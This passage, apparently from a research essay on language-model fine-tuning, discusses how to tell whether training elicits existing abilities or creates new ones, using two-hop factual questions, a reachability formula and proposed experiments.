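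A few examples can be enough because they may only need to show the model what kind of answer the experimenter wants. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can rule out two of these replies without teaching the model any arithmetic.

EDL measures how much better a model predicts, but not how it reaches its answers. A model could learn from very few examples to answer "English" to every question about official languages. Its EDL would be small, as in elicitation, even though training revealed no ability to chain facts. Learning the format of the answers also produces a quick early improvement, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons should keep the method fixed.

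Another approach limits the size of the update that training can make. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates of less than a kilobyte often came close to full fine-tuning, but only for large models trained with reinforcement learning.

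A similar test for two-hop questions would be informative. One hundred 16-bit parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, or about 8 bits for each of the 191 relation pairs in Wu and Tsioutsiouliklis's training data. This leaves almost no room for a new lookup procedure for each pair, but it might be enough to switch on procedures the model already has.

### What the model could already reach

In May 2026, Li and Liu, in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, proposed judging a gain by what the model could produce before training. They call training elicitation if it makes already reachable behaviour more reliable, and creation if it makes new behaviour reachable. Because a language model gives almost any text some probability, they count a behaviour as reachable only if the model can produce it within a limited budget, such as a reasonable number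 of attempts.

Their formula describes training that rewards good answers but keeps the model close to its original state:

q(y) = p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z.

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, q(y) is its probability after ideal training, and R(y) is the reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original model answers the song question with "Didi Conn" 2 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for this answer and 0 for any other, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 75 per cent. The original model already had a 64 per cent chance of giving this answer at least once in 50 attempts, so on Li and Liu's account the change is elicitation rather than a new ability.

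If the original probability had been one in a million, the same training would have raised it to only about 0.015 per cent. To reach 75 per cent, the model would have needed something more, such as new information from worked examples or a search that kept promising partial solutions. Li and Liu therefore reject the common view that supervised fine-tuning only elicits abilities while reinforcement learning creates them, since each method can elicit or create abilities.

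Repeated sampling predicts how quickly models learn single facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the official identifiers of 800 medical terms. Identifiers that the original model had given correctly at least once in 50 attempts took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn, compared with 11.4 for the rest. The model still learned about 70 per cent of the rest within 20 passes, so the same training run both strengthened facts the model could already sometimes recall and added new ones.

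For two-hop questions, repeated sampling is harder to interpret. A model that guesses at random among ten answers will almost always be right at least once in 50 attempts, so it can produce the right name without being able to chain the facts. The formula applies to questions that training rewards directly. It does not describe how the improvement carries over to other questions, which is the main thing that tests with new entities measure.

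### Two models with the same score

Two fine-tuned copies of Llama could both answer 26 per cent of the test questions correctly using different methods. One could use a general procedure that finds the bridge entity and then looks up whatever relation comes next. The other could use 191 separate rules, one for each relation pair in its training data, with some rules going through the bridge entity and others relying on clues such as a person's name. Because the test uses the same 191 pairs, the scores would not show which model used which method.

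Testing the two models on new pairs of familiar relations would probably distinguish them. If the training data include the spouse of a performer and the birthplace of a composer, the test could ask for the spouse of a composer. The first model should keep most of its advantage over the untuned model, and the second should lose most of it. However, a rule for performers might also work for composers, so the test should include pairs with less similar relations.

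Testing a model on longer paths tells us more when it succeeds than when it fails. A model that follows three hops after training on two probably has a procedure it can reuse. But a model with a general two-hop procedure may still fail, because it could run out of layers before the third lookup.

Longer chains are a fairer test when models can write out their steps. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46.4 to 73.7 per cent. A problem's structure can matter as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine numbers into a target value. The models then solved larger problems and some with structures they had not seen in training, but certain lopsided structures remained difficult.

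Changing the bridge fact, as in the composer swap, is less useful here because both models could pass. The second model's rule for composers and spouses may use the composer as an intermediate step.

Shuffling the training answers shows how much of the gain comes from format and guessing. An experimenter could train one copy of the model on answers shuffled across all the questions, and another on answers shuffled only among questions with the same relation pair. The first copy can learn the format and which answers are common overall, and the second can also learn which answers are common for each pair. Only the part of the original gain that exceeds the gains of both copies can come from getting the right answer for the particular entity.

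The number of training examples needed for a gain helps distinguish elicitation from teaching. Ten examples can cover at most ten of the 191 pairs. If they produce most of the gain, including on the other 181 pairs, the model probably had a general procedure already. If the gain on all pairs appears only with 10,000 examples, teaching is more likely. If the model learns a separate rule for each pair, its accuracy on a pair should rise only after the training data include that pair. The table lists the verdict each result would support.

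| Result | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|
| Ten examples produce most of the gain, also on pairs outside the ten, and scrambled answers produce none | Elicitation of a general procedure |
| Little gain with 10 or 100 examples and a large one with 10,000, also on unseen pairs | Teaching of a general procedure |
| Accuracy rises only on pairs that training has covered | Separate rules |
| Accuracy rises on paths longer than any in training | A procedure the model can reuse |
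| The answer follows an altered bridge fact | Composition, general or limited to one pair |
| The gain remains when answers are shuffled within each pair | Format or common answers |

The second row is the least secure, because an existing ability might need many examples to bring it out. A control could help, as it did in *oLMpics*. The experimenter could take an otherwise similar model that is known to lack the ability and train it on the same data. If both models needed about 10,000 examples, the original would have shown no advantage. If the control needed a million, the original's need for 10,000 would start to suggest that training had brought out an existing ability.

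Results on unseen relation pairs are harder to interpret when the test uses real people, because pretraining may already have combined the facts about them. The strongest test would therefore use new relation pairs and people whose facts no training text had joined. A model may also have a general procedure for some relations and separate rules for others, in which case only separate results for each relation pair would show the difference.
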